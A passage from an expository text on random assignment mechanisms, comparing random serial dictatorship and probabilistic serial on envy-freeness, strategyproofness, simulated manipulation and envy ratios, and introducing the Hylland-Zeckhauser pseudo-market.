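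1. RSD is strategyproof, so agent 2 can't gain by reporting agent 3's ranking.
2. RSD treats all agents alike, so by reporting agent 3's ranking, agent 2 would get agent 3's lottery.
3. Agent 2 therefore can't prefer agent 3's lottery to their own.

The second step is false. If agent 2 reports b, a, c, two agents now rank b first, and each gets it in only three of the six orders.

| Lottery | a | b | c | Value to agent 2 |
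|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 2's own, reporting truthfully | 1/2 | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1/2 + t/6 |
| Agent 2's own, copying agent 3's report | 1/6 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/6 + t/2 |
| Agent 3's, when agent 2 is truthful | 0 | 5/6 | 1/6 | 5t/6 |

If agent 2 copies agent 3's report, equal treatment gives them the same lottery, but the copying also changes agent 3's lottery from the third row to the second. Agent 3's original lottery was good partly because agent 2 wasn't competing for b as a first choice. Agent 2 can't get that lottery by copying, because copying only changes what agent 2 picks on their own turn. Copying makes agent 2 worse off for every t below 1, as strategyproofness requires, but agent 2 still envies agent 3's original lottery when t is above 3/4.

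### When every utility function leads to some envy

Weak sd-envy-freeness allows a different utility function for each comparison, so an agent may envy someone whatever their utilities are. Aziz and colleagues show this with bundles of several objects. Agent 1 ranks four types of object A, B, C, D, with utilities a > b > c > d > 0, and the agents receive these bundles:

| Agent | Bundle | Its value to agent 1 |
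|---|---|---|
| 1 | One each of A, B, C and D | a + b + c + d |
| 2 | Three of A | 3a |
| 3 | Five of B | 5b |

For agent 1 not to envy agent 2, a + b + c + d must be at least 3a, so a can be at most (b + c + d)/2. Since c and d are both less than b, a must be less than 1.5b. For agent 1 not to envy agent 3, a + b + c + d must be at least 5b, so a + c + d must be at least 4b, and a must be greater than 2b. Each condition can be satisfied on its own, but no utility function satisfies both.

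The same thing can happen when each agent gets one object. Balbuzanov reuses the three lotteries from his example of a truthful report and two lies, and gives them to three agents who all rank the objects a, b, c.

| Agent | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.29 | 0.70 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 0.41 | 0 | 0.59 |

The columns sum to 1, so this is a valid matrix. No lottery dominates another, which makes the matrix weakly sd-envy-free. But agent 1 envies at least one of the other agents at every t, just as at every t at least one of the two lies was better than the truth.

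### What RSD does guarantee

RSD never leaves an agent in agent 1's position in that matrix. Bogomolnaia and Moulin proved that RSD is weakly sd-envy-free, and Balbuzanov showed that their method yields a stronger property, possible envy-freeness, which he calls convex envy-freeness.

A proof can again pair each order with the one in which any two given agents, i and j, trade places. It starts with i's favorite object. If i chooses before j, then j can't get that object, because i would have taken it. If j chooses before i and gets it, then in the paired order i chooses at the same point from the same objects and takes it instead. So every order in which j gets i's favorite is paired with one in which i does, and j's chance of getting it can't be higher than i's.

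If the two chances are equal, i gets the favorite in one order exactly when j gets it in the partner order. Now suppose j gets i's second choice in some order.

- If j chooses before i, then i finds the same objects at that point in the partner order. The favorite can't be among them, or i would take it there and j would have got it here. So i takes the second choice.
- If i chooses before j, then i must have taken the favorite. In the partner order j takes it instead, everyone between them chooses as before, and i finds the objects from which j took the second choice. So i now takes it.

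Again, j's chance can't be higher than i's. The same argument applies down the ranking for as long as the chances are equal, so i has the higher chance of getting the highest-ranked object on which the two lotteries differ. Neither j's lottery nor any mixture of other agents' lotteries can then strictly dominate i's. If each object is worth a small enough fraction of the one above it, i prefers their own lottery to all the others.

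This is similar to the earlier argument about lies under PS. Balbuzanov states both results together, that PS is sd-envy-free but only convexly strategyproof, and that RSD is strategyproof but only convexly envy-free.

Nesterov (2014), in *Fairness and Efficiency in a Random Assignment*, notes that most known weakly envy-free mechanisms are also possibly envy-free, so papers on random assignment rarely separate the two. He gives practical reasons to treat weak envy-freeness as a minimum. If another agent's lottery strictly dominates an agent's own, that agent can prove it from the reported rankings and the matrix, which might support a discrimination lawsuit. An agent whose envy depends on their own t has only private information as evidence.

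Nesterov also suggests that envy of this second kind may fade, because people tend to value things more once they own them. He cites a 2002 review of experiments in which owners asked, on average, about twice what buyers would pay for lotteries over money, and about ten times as much for goods such as reduced food risk. An agent given a good chance of object a might come to value it more, and so stop envying someone with a better chance of object b. This is an extrapolation, as Nesterov found no such experiments on lotteries over things like school places. A change in utilities can remove envy of a dominating lottery only if it also changes the agent's ranking.

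### Equal rankings

If two agents have the same ranking, sd-envy-freeness gives them the same lottery. Each lottery has to dominate the other under that ranking, so their running totals are equal, and so are their probabilities.

It also follows that if two agents' rankings agree from the top down to some object, they get the same chance of each of those objects. Basteck and Ehlers call this property strong equal treatment of equals. Nesterov points out that RSD has it too, because an agent's chance of an object depends on their own ranking only down to that object. In our example, agents 1 and 2 both rank a first, and each has a 1/2 chance of it under either mechanism.

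Nesterov derives a further condition that separates PS from RSD. If two agents rank the same set of objects above some object x, even in different orders, sd-envy-freeness requires them to have the same chance of x. This is because their running totals must be equal both before and after x is included. Agents 2 and 3 both rank a and b above c, so they must have the same chance of c. Under PS each has a 1/4 chance, but under RSD agent 2 has a 1/3 chance and agent 3 only 1/6. This difference shows, without any calculation of expected utility, that RSD isn't sd-envy-free.

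Envy-freeness for given utilities is less strict. Nesterov gives an example where three agents all rank the objects a, b, c and hold the lotteries (0.5, 0, 0.5), (0.3, 0.4, 0.3) and (0.2, 0.6, 0.2). If t is 1/2 for everyone, each lottery is worth 1/2, so nobody envies anybody, though the lotteries differ. The matrix therefore also satisfies possible envy-freeness and weak sd-envy-freeness, so those properties don't require agents with the same ranking to get the same lottery either.

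Equal treatment of equals doesn't imply weak sd-envy-freeness, because it places no restriction on agents whose rankings differ. Katta and Sethuraman note that neither property implies the other.

### A proportional share

A matrix is proportional if every agent finds their lottery at least as good as an equal chance of every object. This equal lottery is a natural benchmark, and some organizers use it. In Nesterov's example, the authorities send each Japanese teacher who applies to work abroad to one of more than 80 Japanese schools, without regard to the teacher's preferences.

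Envy-freeness implies proportionality. If agent i envies no one, then i values their own lottery at least as much as any other agent's, and so at least as much as the average of all n lotteries. Each object goes to exactly one agent, so i's expected utilities for the n lotteries add up to the sum of i's utilities for all the objects. Their average is therefore i's expected utility from the equal lottery. With three objects, that value is (1 + t)/3.

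Similarly, an sd-envy-free matrix gives every agent i a lottery that dominates the equal lottery. For each k, the agents' chances of getting one of i's top k objects add up to k, and i's chance is at least as high as anyone's, so it is at least k/n.

| If a matrix is | Agents with the same ranking get | Each agent does at least as well as with the equal lottery |
|---|---|---|
| sd-envy-free | The same lottery | For all consistent utility functions |
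| Envy-free for given utilities | Possibly different lotteries | For the given utility functions |
| Possibly envy-free | Possibly different lotteries | For some consistent utility function |
| Weakly sd-envy-free | Possibly different lotteries | Perhaps for none |

Balbuzanov's matrix illustrates the last row. Agent 1 has a 0.30 chance of a and a 0.60 chance of a or b. The equal lottery would raise these chances to 1/3 and 2/3, so agent 1 would be better off with it whatever t is, even though no single agent's lottery dominates agent 1's.

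With three or more agents, proportionality doesn't imply envy-freeness. Nesterov shows that RSD always gives agents lotteries that dominate the equal one. An agent has a 1/n chance of each place in the order, and an agent in place k gets at least their k-th choice, because only k − 1 objects have been taken. The chance of a top-k object is therefore at least k/n. Agent 2's RSD lottery meets this standard, with a 1/2 chance of their first choice and a 2/3 chance of one of their top two, but agent 2 may still envy agent 3. With two agents, the two standards coincide, because the other agent's lottery is whatever is left, so if an agent values their own lottery at no less than the average, they value the other at no more than the average.

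An organizer could satisfy every definition in the table by ignoring the reports and giving everyone the equal lottery. In our example, agent 1 would then have a 1/3 chance of b, their last choice, and agent 3 a 1/3 chance of a, though both would gain by trading those chances. Envy-freeness is therefore informative mainly when combined with an efficiency requirement.

### Checking a matrix

To check envy-freeness for given utilities, we compute each agent's expected utility from each lottery. To check the two sd versions, we compare running totals for every ordered pair of agents, as in the table of six comparisons. With n agents and m objects, this takes about n²m steps.

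Possible envy-freeness is harder to check because a single utility function has to satisfy all of an agent's comparisons at once. With three objects, each comparison restricts t to an interval, and we check whether the intervals overlap. Under RSD, agent 2 doesn't envy agent 1 for any t and doesn't envy agent 3 when t is at most 3/4, so every t up to 3/4 satisfies both comparisons. With more objects, Aziz and colleagues use a linear program, which finds numbers that satisfy linear inequalities. The unknowns are the agent's utilities, which have to decrease down the ranking and make the agent's own lottery at least as good as each of the others.

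*Verification of Stochastic Dominance Envy-Freeness in Time Proportional to Input Size* (Choi, 2026) gives a faster way to check the sd version when agents receive several whole objects each. The algorithm goes down each agent's ranking once, counting how many of the objects so far belong to each agent. Each new object changes only its owner's count, so the algorithm only has to compare that count with the count of the agent whose ranking it is. This takes about nm steps, which for 1,000 agents and 10,000 objects is 10 million instead of 10 billion. The shortcut doesn't carry over directly to a matrix of probabilities, where many agents can share the same object and all their totals may change at once.

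### Envy after the draw

None of these definitions prevents envy once agents know what they have received, as with the housemates' coin toss. A drawn assignment is free of envy only if everyone gets their first choice, which is impossible in our example because agents 1 and 2 both rank a first.

Sd-envy-freeness gives each agent at least a 1/n chance of their first choice, and so at least a 1/n chance of envying no one. Beyond that, much depends on how the organizer draws from the matrix. Kawase, Suksompong and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposition Envy-Freeness in Random Assignment*, give the example of three agents who all rank the objects a, b, c and have a 1/3 chance of each. The organizer could choose among three assignments with equal probability:

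| Assignment | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | a | b | c |
| Second | b | c | a |
| Third | c | a | b |

The matrix is sd-envy-free, but agent 2 envies agent 1 in the first two assignments, which together have probability 2/3. If the organizer instead draws from all six assignments with equal probability, no agent envies any given other agent more than half the time. Extending the first draw to n agents by rotating the objects in a cycle raises its 2/3 chance of envy to (n − 1)/n. Agents could notice this if the organizer explained the draw or repeated it often enough.

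Kawase and colleagues call a draw decomposition envy-free if, for every pair of agents i and j, the chance that i envies j after the draw is at most 1/2. A limit below 1/2 would be impossible to guarantee, because when two agents have the same ranking, one of them always envies the other, so the two chances add up to 1.

RSD always meets this condition, because i chooses before j in half of the orders and can't envy j in those. Agent 2 may envy agent 3's lottery before the draw, but prefers agent 3's object to its own in only two of the six orders.

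For PS the answer is only partly known. Kawase and colleagues prove that any sd-envy-free matrix has a decomposition envy-free draw if there are at most three agents, or if the agents have at most two different rankings among them. For three agents, the method takes the smallest entry in the matrix, p, and gives each of the six assignments probability p/2, which uses up p of every entry. The remaining matrix has at least one zero, and there is only one way to draw from it. For two rankings, the method shuffles objects among agents with the same ranking, so that any two such agents are equally likely to get the better of their two objects.

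A computer search found a suitable draw for every PS matrix with four agents, but whether one always exists for more agents is an open question. Kawase and colleagues show that such a draw can't always be found by mixing serial dictatorships so that every order of agents is as likely as its reverse. They give a four-agent PS matrix that no such mix produces. They also prove that every PS matrix with n ≥ 3 agents has a draw in which the chance of envying any given agent is at most (n − 2)/(n − 1). For ten agents, this bound is 8/9, still far from 1/2.

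Decomposition envy-freeness measures how often an agent envies another, but not how much, so it can't replace the conditions on lotteries. Suppose agent 1 ranks three objects a, b, c from best to worst, agent 2 ranks them b, c, a, and agent 3 ranks them c, a, b. A fair coin toss either gives everyone their first choice or gives agents 1, 2 and 3 the objects c, a and b, respectively. Agent 1 envies agent 2 only half the time, but under agent 1's ranking, agent 2's even chance of a or b dominates agent 1's even chance of a or c.

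The opposite can happen too. In another of their examples, agent 1 ranks the objects a, b, c and is certain to get b, while agent 2 has a 0.9 chance of a and a 0.1 chance of c. If agent 1's t is above 0.9, agent 1 prefers their own lottery but envies agent 2 in nine draws out of ten.

When agents receive several objects each, the organizer can also limit the size of any envy after the draw. In *Simultaneously Achieving Ex-ante and Ex-post Fairness*, Aziz considers two agents who both rank three items a, b, c, in that order, and have a 1/2 chance of each. A coin toss that gives one agent everything and the other nothing produces these chances, and so does one that gives one agent a and the other b and c. Aziz shows that an organizer can always draw from the PS matrix so that any envy would disappear if we removed a single item from the envied agent's bundle. This guarantee doesn't help in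 the assignment problem, because each agent has only one object and removing it always eliminates the envy.

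## Measuring envy and gains from lying under chosen utility functions

Some agents can gain by lying under PS, and some envy others under RSD, but the definitions of strategyproofness and envy-freeness don't measure how often this happens or how large the gain or envy is. To measure either, researchers have to assign utilities to the ranks. Some choose a formula that turns each rank into a utility and then simulate many groups of agents. Others look for the utility function that maximizes the envy or the gain. Either way, the results can depend on the zero and unit of the utility scale, which expected utility theory doesn't fix.

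### From ranks to utilities

The simplest formula gives an object one point for every object ranked below it. Three objects are then worth 2, 1 and 0, so the middle value t is 1/2. These are linear utilities, also called Borda utilities after a voting rule that awards points the same way.

Hosseini and colleagues add a parameter, α, that bends the scale. If an agent ranks k objects below a given object, its utility is

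(1 − e^(−αk)) / α,

or simply k when α = 0. This is the curve that Alaoui and Penta use for attitudes to risk, with k in place of strength of preference. Each gap between neighboring objects is e^α times the gap above it. When α is positive, the gaps widen toward the bottom of the ranking, and the agent cares most about avoiding their last choice. When α is negative, the agent cares most about getting their first.

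With three objects, t is (1 − e^(−α)) / (1 − e^(−2α)). The denominator equals (1 − e^(−α))(1 + e^(−α)), so

t = 1 / (1 + e^(−α)).

In our example, agent 3 gains by lying under PS, and agent 2 envies agent 3 under RSD, only when their own t is above 3/4. This requires e^(−α) < 1/3, so α must be above ln 3, about 1.10.

| α | t | Agent 3's gain from lying under PS | Agent 2's preference for agent 3's RSD lottery |
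|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.12 | −0.21 | −0.42 |
| −1 | 0.27 | −0.16 | −0.32 |
| 0 | 0.50 | −0.08 | −0.17 |
| 1 | 0.73 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| ln 3 | 0.75 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.04 | 0.09 |

(The last two columns are differences in expected utility on the scale from 0 to 1. A negative number means that the agent prefers telling the truth, or their own lottery.)

The threshold depends on the number of objects. With four agents and four objects, an agent can gain by lying under PS if their second choice is worth more than half as much as their first and their last choice is worth zero. Under the exponential formula, this happens when α is above about −0.48. Agents with linear utilities can therefore gain by lying in a group of four, where they value their second choice at two-thirds of their first, but never in a group of three.

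Hosseini and colleagues call agents with a positive α risk-averse and those with a negative α risk-seeking. As we saw, a ranking alone can't justify these labels. The formula also covers only a small part of the utility functions that fit a ranking of four or more objects. For example, no α produces the utilities 1, 0.9, 0.1 and 0, because the largest gap is in the middle. The simulations therefore leave out agents who find half of the objects good and the other half bad.

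### What the simulations found

Hosseini and colleagues published their simulations in 2017 and revised them for a journal the following year. They varied the numbers of agents and objects independently, each from two to eight. All agents in a group had the same α, which was −2, −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5, 1 or 2, but their rankings could differ. For each profile (one ranking per agent), they computed both matrices, then checked whether any agent could gain by lying under PS and counted the agents who envied someone under RSD.

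The next table gives their results for equal numbers of agents and objects.

| Agents and objects | Profiles where a lie pays under PS: α = −1 | α = 0 | α = 1 | α = 2 | Agents who envy someone under RSD: α = 0 | α = 1 | α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 28% | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| 4 | 0% | 11% | 47% | 67% | 0% | 8% | 16% |
| 6 | 0% | 35% | 94% | 95% | 0% | 13% | 24% |
| 8 | 0% | 60% | 99% | 100% | 0% | 15% | 29% |

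Depending on α, PS can thus look almost immune to lying or almost always open to it. The ordinal definitions can't distinguish these cases. With eight agents, Hosseini and colleagues found that 69% of agents would envy someone under RSD for at least some utility function consistent with their ranking, but the share was zero with linear utilities.

Three agents have 6³ = 216 possible profiles, few enough to check by hand. RSD and PS give different matrices in 72 of them. In these profiles, as in our example, two agents share a first choice, and exactly one of those two ranks the third agent's first choice second. When t is above 3/4, that agent envies the third under RSD, so one in nine agents (11%) is envious across all 216 profiles.

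An agent can gain by lying under PS in 54 of the 216 profiles, or 25%. Of these, 36 have the pattern of our example. In the other 18, apart from relabeling, two agents rank the objects a, b, c and the third ranks them b, c, a. One of the first two can then report b, a, c, which changes the liar's chances of a, b and c from 1/2, 1/6 and 1/3 to 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. As in our example, this lie helps only when t is above 3/4, so the first row of the table has zeros for every α up to 1.

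The published 28% and 10% are close to the exact 25% and 11%. The published figures are better read as estimates from samples, with errors of a few percentage points. Hosseini and colleagues write that their data cover every possible profile, but that can't be true of the larger groups, because eight agents with eight objects have about 7 × 10³⁶ profiles.

### How large the gains and the envy were

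The simulations also measured how much the most successful liar gained, as a percentage of their truthful expected utility. With equal numbers of agents and objects, the average gain was about 1% or less for linear utilities and 2% to 5% for α = 2. These averages seem to include profiles in which no agent gains by lying. With three agents and α = 2, the best lie raises expected utility by about 6% on average in the 54 profiles where lying helps, and by 1.5% across all 216 profiles. The published figure is 2%, which is closer to the second average.

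Envy under RSD was also small on average. When there were as many agents as objects, the total envy of all agents was never more than about 0.01, on a scale where each agent's utilities add up to 1. About a quarter of the agents accounted for more than half of it.

With more objects than agents, both problems were more common. At α = 2, for example, 57% of agents were envious when seven agents shared eight objects. Much of this came from the version of RSD in the simulations, which lets the first agent take all the extra objects. Hosseini and colleagues acknowledge that this version is the worst case for fairness.

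Further simulations tested whether the results depended on random rankings, using groups of three to six agents whose rankings clustered around one or more common rankings. The patterns were similar. With as many objects as agents, α = 2 and five common rankings, some agent could gain by lying under PS in 21% of profiles for three agents and 94% for six. At α = −2, no agent could gain by lying.

### Later experiments on lying

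*Bounded Incentives in Manipulating the Probabilistic Serial Rule* reports a later experiment on gains from lying, which used different utilities and larger groups and so was not a replication. The researchers generated 10,000 random profiles for each group size from 8 to 20, with as many objects as agents. One agent valued their top k objects at almost 1 and the rest at almost 0, with k between 2 and 6. The researchers tried all k! orders of those top objects to find the agent's best lie. On average, the best lie multiplied the agent's expected utility by 1.02 to 1.06, far below the worst case of 1.5. The average gain rose with group size and fell as k increased.

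All-or-nothing utilities were chosen because they maximize the ratio of an agent's expected utility from lying to its expected utility from telling the truth. If utilities are non-negative, expected utility is a weighted sum of the running totals of probability used in stochastic dominance, with the gaps between consecutive utilities as weights. The weights are the same for the truth and the lie, so the ratio can't exceed the largest ratio between a total under the lie and the same total under the truth. A utility function that puts almost all of its weight on the total with the largest ratio comes arbitrarily close to this limit.

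Both experiments assume that the liar knows everyone else's ranking and finds the best possible lie. Finding that lie is NP-hard in general, so no efficient method is known. *Bounded Incentives* also cites a 2014 laboratory experiment by Hugh-Jones and colleagues, in which people did not manipulate PS optimally. But Hosseini and colleagues cite the same research as showing that people often misreported even when doing so didn't help them.

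### Why welfare totals need a common scale

Hosseini and colleagues also compared total expected utility under the two mechanisms, assuming that everyone reports truthfully. With equal numbers of agents and objects, the total under PS ranged from 1.2% below that under RSD, with three agents and α = −2, to 1.5% above it, with eight agents. With more objects than agents, the total under PS could be much higher, for example 91% higher with three agents and eight objects at α = −2, but this again partly reflects the version of RSD used in the simulations.

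The three-agent case shows why the sign changes. In the 72 profiles where the two matrices differ, moving from RSD to PS raises one agent's expected utility by t/12. The third agent loses 1/12 if the object they get more often under PS is their last choice, and (1 − t)/12 if it is their second choice. Both cases are equally common, so the average change in total expected utility is (3t − 2)/24. PS gives a higher total on average when t is above 2/3, or equivalently when α is above ln 2 (about 0.69).

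This calculation needs a common scale for different agents' utilities. Giving all agents the same α and the same formula provides one, but this assumes that every agent gains the same amount by moving from their last choice to their first.

In the earlier example with utilities of 10, 9 and 1 for agents 1 and 2, and 10, 6 and 4 for agent 3, total utility is 1/6 higher under PS than under RSD. If we rescale each agent's utilities to run from 0 to 1, RSD has the higher total. Agent 2's t is 8/9, so agent 2 gains (8/9)/12 = 2/27 from switching to PS, while agent 3 loses 1/12, which is slightly more.

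| How each agent's utilities are scaled | Total under PS minus total under RSD |
|---|---|
| As given | 1/6 |
| Divided by their sum | 1/120 |
| First choice 1, last choice 0 | −1/108 |
| Last choice 0, then divided by their sum | −0.023 |

Each agent has the same preferences over lotteries in every row. The rows differ only in the weights they give to agent 2's gain and agent 3's loss. Even the common practice of scaling each agent's utilities to add up to 1 can favor either mechanism, depending on whether we first set the utility of the last choice to 0. The simulations used the method in the last row. This did not affect the comparison within a single simulation, because all agents had the same α and therefore the same divisor.

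The choice of utilities can also change which mechanism performs best in larger comparisons. In *Average-case comparison of random assignment algorithms*, Lo and Wilson used linear utilities to compare RSD and PS with several lesser-known rules, for up to 50 agents. The highest total utility came from a rule that adds a round of trading to a procedure based on Yankee Swap, a party game in which players can steal each other's presents. But when Lo and Wilson counted only first choices in groups of three and four agents, versions of the Boston mechanism clearly did better.

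Some comparisons look at the worst-off agent instead of the total. Mackenzie and Mattei and their co-authors tested RSD and PS this way with several classes of utility functions. This measure also needs a common scale, because we have to decide which agent is worst off.

By contrast, the shares of envious agents and manipulable profiles depend on α but not on how the researchers scaled the utilities.

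### The envy ratio

A different way to measure envy is to compare two lotteries on one agent's own scale. The envy ratio of agent i toward agent j is

(expected utility of j's lottery, by i's utilities) / (expected utility of i's own lottery).

A ratio above 1 means that i envies j. The envy ratio of a mechanism is the smallest number that no such ratio exceeds, for any rankings and non-negative utilities.

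In our example, agent 2's ratio toward agent 3 under RSD is (5t/6) / (1/2 + t/6), or

5t / (3 + t).

It equals 1 at t = 3/4 and approaches 5/4 as t approaches 1. At t = 0.88, the value for α = 2, it is about 1.13.

Larger groups can produce higher ratios. In *Breaking the Envy Cycle* (2023), Feldman and colleagues gave a series of examples in which RSD's ratio approaches √2, or about 1.414, but they didn't know whether it could go higher. In July 2026, Connor and colleagues proved that it can't, so RSD's envy ratio is exactly √2.

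### A short proof that the ratio is at most 2

The pairing used earlier gives a weaker limit. It matches each order in which agent i chooses before agent j with the order in which the two swap places. Let x be the object that i takes in the first order.

- In the first order, j chooses after i, from objects that i passed over. So i values j's object at no more than x.
- In the second order, j chooses at the point where i did before, from the same set of objects. Since x was i's favorite in that set, i again values j's object at no more than x.

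Over the two orders, j's objects are together worth at most twice as much to i as x. Agent i's own objects are together worth at least as much as x, because i gets x in the first order and an object of non-negative value in the second. The ratio of the first total to the second is at most 2 for each pair of orders, so it is at most 2 overall.

Our example shows why the true limit is lower. Agent 2 values the three pairs of orders as follows.

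| Agent 1's place | Agent 2's own objects | Agent 3's objects |
|---|---|---|
| First | t | t |
| Middle | 1 | 2t |
| Last | 2 | 2t |
| Total | 3 + t | 5t |

As t approaches 1, the ratio in the middle row approaches 2. But the other two rows, where agent 2 does at least as well as agent 3, bring the overall ratio down to 5/4. The full proof has to establish how common pairs like the one in the middle row can be.

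### How the limit falls to √2

Connor and colleagues first fix the order of everyone except i and j, so only the places where i and j join the line can vary. The overall ratio can't exceed the highest ratio among these fixed orders, so it is enough to bound the ratio for an arbitrary one.

Suppose that s of the other agents have chosen, with neither i nor j having taken anything. Let Δ(s) be the difference in value, to agent i, between the best remaining object and the second best. Now suppose that one of i and j joins the line after s others and the other joins after r others, where r is at least s. Connor and colleagues compare the two orders in which i and j could fill these places:

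1. If j takes i's favorite when j goes first, then j's two objects are worth no more to i than i's own two.
2. If j takes something else, j's two objects can be worth more to i, but by at most Δ(r) − Δ(s).

So j can come out ahead only if the gap between i's best and second-best remaining objects grows as the others choose. The gap grows this way for agent 2 in our example. Before agent 1 chooses, agent 2 values a and b almost equally when t is close to 1. Once agent 1 has taken a, agent 2's best remaining object is b and the second-best is c, which agent 2 values at zero.

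Adding up these limits gives a formula for the highest possible ratio. Connor and colleagues show that the formula is largest when agent i values every object at either 0 or 1. Call an object good if its value is 1. Let g be the number of places in the line, counted among the other agents, at which at least one good object would remain, and let h be the number at which at least two would remain. The ratio is then at most

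1 + 2h(g − h) / [g(g + 1) + h(h + 1)].

In our example, agent 2 could join the line before or after agent 1. As t approaches 1, a and b both become good. At least one good object is left at both places, so g = 2, but two good objects are left only before agent 1 has chosen, so h = 1. The formula gives 1 + 2/8 = 5/4, the ratio we found.

For large g, the limit depends only on the fraction p = h/g and becomes 1 + 2p(1 − p)/(1 + p²). Its maximum is √2, at p = √2 − 1.

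A simplified version of the examples in *Breaking the Envy Cycle* reaches this limit. Agent i likes object b and a group of k other objects. Agent j wants b first, and all the other agents want the k objects first. Only i and j want b. If there are n other agents and k is about 0.41n, agent i gets a good object about 59% of the time. Agent j gets an object that i considers good about 83% of the time, which is higher by a factor of about √2. This happens because i tries for one of the k objects first and often then finds b gone too, while j goes straight to b.

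The formula also gives the highest possible ratio for each size of group, because examples of this kind come arbitrarily close to it.

| Number of agents | Highest possible envy ratio under RSD |
|---|---|
| 3 | 1.250 |
| 4 | 1.286 |
| 10 | 1.364 |
| 100 | 1.409 |
| No limit | 1.414 |

These are worst cases that require a particular pattern of competition and an agent who is almost indifferent among many good objects. The exponential formula never produces such an agent when there are several good and several bad objects, so these cases couldn't have appeared in the simulations.

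### When agents take several objects

The limit of √2 still holds if the numbers of agents and objects differ, as long as each agent takes only one object. Connor and colleagues also study agents who choose in several rounds and value a bundle at the sum of its objects' values. The limit remains √2 if the organizer draws a new order for each round, but rises to an unknown value between 1.5 and 1.71 if the first order applies to every round.

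A two-round example shows why keeping the same order is worse. Suppose agents i and j both want the same three objects, and many other agents want one of them in the second round. If j goes before i, j can get two of the three while i gets one. If i goes first, another agent usually takes the third object before either i or j can choose again, so each gets one. On average, j gets about 1.5 objects that i values almost equally, and i gets one.

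These results assume that agents always pick their favorite remaining object, although agents who choose in several rounds can sometimes gain by doing otherwise.

### What counts as zero

The envy ratio doesn't require comparing utilities between people, but like any ratio of expected utilities, it requires a meaningful zero on each person's scale. Adding a constant C to all of an agent's utilities adds C to both the numerator and the denominator, so the ratio approaches 1 as C grows.

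Suppose agent 2's t is 0.9. On the scale from 0 to 1, their own RSD lottery is worth 0.65 and agent 3's is worth 0.75.

| Constant added to every utility | Own lottery | Agent 3's lottery | Envy ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 1.67 |
| 0 | 0.65 | 0.75 | 1.15 |
| 1 | 1.65 | 1.75 | 1.06 |
| 10 | 10.65 | 10.75 | 1.01 |

The first row breaks the √2 limit because c, the last choice, now has a negative value, which the theorem doesn't allow. If we set the value of receiving nothing to zero, which is a natural choice, the theorem doesn't apply to a student who would rather have no room than the worst one.

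We can avoid the problem by measuring envy as a difference in utility and dividing it by the gap in utility between the agent's first and last choices. Changing the zero or the unit of the utility function doesn't affect this number. In the table, it is 0.1 in every row, which means that agent 2 would value the switch to agent 3's lottery as much as moving 10 percentage points of probability from their last choice to their first.

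The steps in Connor and colleagues' proof also show that, with N agents, this difference can't exceed h(g − h) / [N(N − 1)]. Since g is at most N − 1, the limit is always below 1/4, and for three agents it is 1/6. So whatever zero we choose, no agent under RSD would value switching to someone else's lottery as much as moving 25 percentage points of probability from their last choice to their first.

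## Mechanisms that ask for utilities instead of rankings

RSD and PS use only rankings. A cardinal mechanism uses reported utilities, so it can also distinguish between two agents who rank the objects the same way but would accept different risks.

### Three identical rankings

Suppose three agents all prefer object a to b and b to c. The first two have utilities 1, 0.2 and 0 for a, b and c, so they care mostly about getting a. The third has utilities 1, 0.8 and 0, so it cares mostly about avoiding c.

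Sd-envy-freeness requires agents with the same ranking to get the same lottery, so all three agents must get each object with probability 1/3. An organizer who knew the utilities could instead give b to the third agent and toss a coin to assign a and c to the other two.

| Agent | Utilities of a, b, c | Equal chance of each object | b for the third agent, coin toss for the others |
|---|---|---|---|
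| First | 1, 0.2, 0 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Second | 1, 0.2, 0 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Third | 1, 0.8, 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 |

Everyone gains from the second arrangement, and no one envies anyone, because the first two agents value b at only 0.2 and the third values the coin toss at only 0.5. More generally, this arrangement makes all three better off whenever the middle value t is below 1/2 for the first two agents and above 1/2 for the third. An ordinal mechanism can't find it, because it receives three identical rankings, which don't show which agent should get b.

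Hylland and Zeckhauser used almost the same numbers to separate two kinds of efficiency. An assignment is ex post efficient if no exchange of the objects received could help someone without hurting anyone else. When everyone ranks the objects the same way, every assignment is ex post efficient. A matrix is ex ante efficient if no other matrix gives someone a higher expected utility and no one a lower one. The equal lottery is not ex ante efficient here, although every assignment drawn from it is ex post efficient. Hylland and Zeckhauser also prove that ex ante efficiency implies ex post efficiency.

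### The cost of ignoring intensities

In this example, the first two agents gain 25% and the third gains about 33%. Vazirani and Yannakakis, in *Computational Complexity of the Hylland-Zeckhauser Mechanism for One-Sided Matching Markets*, cite an example with n agents where using utilities raises everyone's expected utility by a factor that grows logarithmically with n. They also cite a proof that no ordinal mechanism can guarantee more than about 1/√n of the maximum total utility. Only the second result depends on a common scale for different agents' utilities.

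A common scale also matters in an example from Vazirani and Yannakakis, in which two students rate four courses from 0 to 100. The first student gives A, B, C and D the scores 100, 95, 2 and 0, and the second gives them 100, 5, 2 and 0. Course A has one free place. Vazirani and Yannakakis consider it desirable to give B to the first student and A to the second, while a mechanism that uses only the rankings would toss a coin. Compared with the coin toss, the second student's expected score rises from 52.5 to 100, but the first student's falls from 97.5 to 95, so this assignment is justified only if a point means the same to both students. The first student would also envy the second, so no mechanism that is envy-free for the reported utilities could choose it. The example with three identical rankings is a better argument for collecting utilities, because everyone in it gains.

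A larger market doesn't remove the efficiency loss from using only rankings. *A Pseudo-Market Approach to Allocation with Priorities* (He, Miralles and colleagues, 2018) cites results by Liu and Pycia that sensible ordinal mechanisms all become nearly equivalent as markets grow, while mechanisms that use utilities keep their efficiency advantage. We can see why by copying the example a hundred times. An ordinal mechanism then receives 300 identical rankings instead of three, which still give it no basis for choosing who should get b.

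### Buying probabilities with artificial money

Hylland and Zeckhauser's mechanism, the pseudo-market, finds such arrangements by simulating a market for probabilities. It works as follows:

1. Each agent reports a utility for every object and receives a budget of 1 unit of artificial money, which has no use outside the mechanism.
2. Each object has a price, the same for everyone. A 40% chance of an object costs 40% of its price.
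3. The mechanism buys each agent the lottery with the highest expected utility, by that agent's report, among all lotteries that cost no more than the budget. If several are equally good, it buys the cheapest.
4. The prices must clear the market, which means that the probabilities bought of each object add up to exactly 1.

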